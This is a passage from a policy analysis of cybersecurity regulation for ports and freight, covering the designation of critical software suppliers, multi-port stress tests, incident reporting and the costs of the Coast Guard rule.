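| Guidance on AI in machinery: voluntary | Advice to operators | None | Recommends failsafes | Mostly about one operator's systems |

None of these laws and standards limits how much of a country's freight may depend on one supplier. A fixed limit might force a port to leave the most reliable supplier because too many others had chosen it. Requiring extra safeguards as a supplier's share grows would be more sensible.

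### Designating critical suppliers

Finance has a working model for overseeing critical technology suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU financial supervisors designate technology companies whose failure could disrupt many important firms and which those firms would struggle to replace. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand information, inspect the companies and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using a supplier.

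A freight version could begin with terminal operating systems, warehouse software and the message systems that ports share. Regulators would ask each supplier which terminals it could halt, how it tests updates and how quickly customers could switch to something else. The answers would help regulators see dependencies that no single port can see. A bill that the British government introduced in November 2025 included a similar power to designate critical suppliers to essential services, so the idea has already moved beyond finance.

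Reed and colleagues give a further reason to regulate suppliers. An AI tool's developer knows its weaknesses, the company that adapts it knows what has changed, and the customer knows how it will be used. If only the customer has a legal duty, it must answer for risks that others created and may have kept secret. Microsoft funded the research, but that is little reason to distrust the conclusion, which would put more duties on companies like Microsoft. The study covers finance, online platforms and data protection rather than ports.

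Designation could also increase market concentration. Customers may treat it as a mark of quality, and large suppliers can more easily afford the paperwork. The risk is greater in port software than in cloud computing because the market for terminal operating systems is small. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring designated suppliers to let customers export their records in a format that rival systems can read.

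The finance regime is too new to show whether designation prevents outages.

### Testing several ports together

A stress test examines what would happen in a severe but plausible emergency. In 2024 the European Central Bank gave 109 banks a scenario in which an attack had already damaged their main databases, so they could not answer that their defences would hold. It asked how they would respond and recover, and required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery test.

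Freight needs a test that covers several sites at once. Suppose five ports each handle 80 containers an hour and could handle 100. Each plans to send its cargo to the other four if it closes. Each plan works if only one port closes, because the other four have a combined spare capacity of 80 containers an hour. If a shared supplier's failure closes two ports, 160 containers an hour have to be diverted, but the remaining three ports can take only 60. That shortfall of 100 an hour adds up to 9,600 unhandled containers after four days.

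No port could find this problem by testing its own plan, because all five plans rely on the same spare capacity. A regulator could find it with a spreadsheet if the ports gave honest capacity figures and listed their suppliers. The regulator could then test harder cases, such as losing two ports while the railway is running at 60%.

The ports compete, so they would rather not show each other these figures. A regulator could keep the figures secret and publish only the overall result. Secrecy would also help because an attacker could use a list of the most damaging pairs of ports. But customers need to know that their fallback is unreliable, and a regulator could tell them so without explaining why.

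### Shared warnings and incident reports

Small port firms often lack the staff to follow new threats. Ferm, a network that began in Rotterdam and now serves Dutch ports, passes warnings to its members and organises joint exercises. A warning is very easy to copy, so sharing it makes more sense than having every firm find the same threat for itself. But competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other, and firms may take warnings without offering any.

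There seems to be no public comparison of outages among Ferm members and non-members. The theft of staff data from the Port of Rotterdam in 2026 shows that members can still be breached, but one theft is little evidence of whether membership helps.

The best evidence that any of these measures helps other organisations comes from the Port of Houston. On 19 August 2021 attackers reached one of its servers, and staff contained the intrusion before it affected operations. Wolski (2026), the port's security officer at the time, recalls in *Ports May Only Have Seconds to React to a Cyber Attack* that reporting the intrusion was voluntary. The port told the Coast Guard anyway, and within four weeks its report had contributed to a federal warning to every organisation using the same software. The report also helped investigators uncover Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group.

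Wolski has an interest in presenting his own team's work as a success, and nobody can count the break-ins that the warning prevented. Four weeks is also slow compared with a case he cites, in which an attacker spread from one system to others in 27 seconds. A warning can protect only the organisations that attackers have not yet reached.

Voluntary reporting leaves large gaps. The US National Response Center received about 18 cyber incident reports a year from port and offshore facilities between 2018 and 2022, or roughly one per 200 facilities. It is more likely that operators reported few serious incidents than that such incidents were rare.

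Mandatory reports should improve those counts, but they will help researchers and customers less if governments keep them secret. Regulators could publish a short version of each report after six months, giving the type of system that stopped, how long it was down, which other sites stopped with it and how much cargo still moved. These details wouldn't help an attacker much, and they would supply most of the figures needed to judge whether two ports are likely to fail together.

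### Cost, slow repairs and paper compliance

The Coast Guard expects its rule to cost $138.7 million a year and could not quantify the benefits. Maersk lost $250–300 million to NotPetya, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one loss of that size about every two years. If customers lost another four times that amount, preventing one such attack about every ten years would be enough. This is a rough guide because neither loss figure is specific to ports, but it shows that the break-even point depends heavily on whether the regulator counts customers' losses.

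The Coast Guard also argues that its rule could have prevented or reduced those losses. In 2016, a year before the attack, Maersk's computer staff had pointed out old operating systems, poor updating and a lack of barriers between networks, but the company did not carry out its plans to fix them. This is a good reason to think the required measures are sensible, but it does not show whether the rule works in practice.

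More testing is not always worth the money. The Coast Guard chose to require penetration tests every five years, which will cost operators about $100 million over a decade. Annual tests would have cost $491 million. The Coast Guard also halved the number of yearly drills it had proposed, partly because a commenter feared that frequent drills would become superficial.

Rules can slow repairs. An operator that wants to change its approved security plan must normally submit the change to the Coast Guard 30 days in advance, though it can take urgent measures immediately if it notifies the Coast Guard. Under the AI Act, a large enough change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, which might lead a supplier to postpone a useful fix. Regulators could allow emergency fixes immediately and assess them afterwards, as the Coast Guard does.

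An operator can comply on paper, with an approved plan, a trained officer and a tested backup, and still be unable to deliver a container when its planning software fails. A rule could instead require large terminals to run on their fallback procedures for four hours every year and report how much cargo they moved.

Such a test would be cheap. At the 5,000-TEU-a-day terminal in the earlier staffing example, with 25% spare capacity, the delay would cost about $35,000 even if staff moved nothing by hand, compared with about $20 million for a real four-day outage. The terminal would also have to pay for extra staff and make sure that the test was safe. Operators would choose a quiet day, so the result would make them look better prepared than they are, but the test would still measure something that the present rules do not require them to measure.
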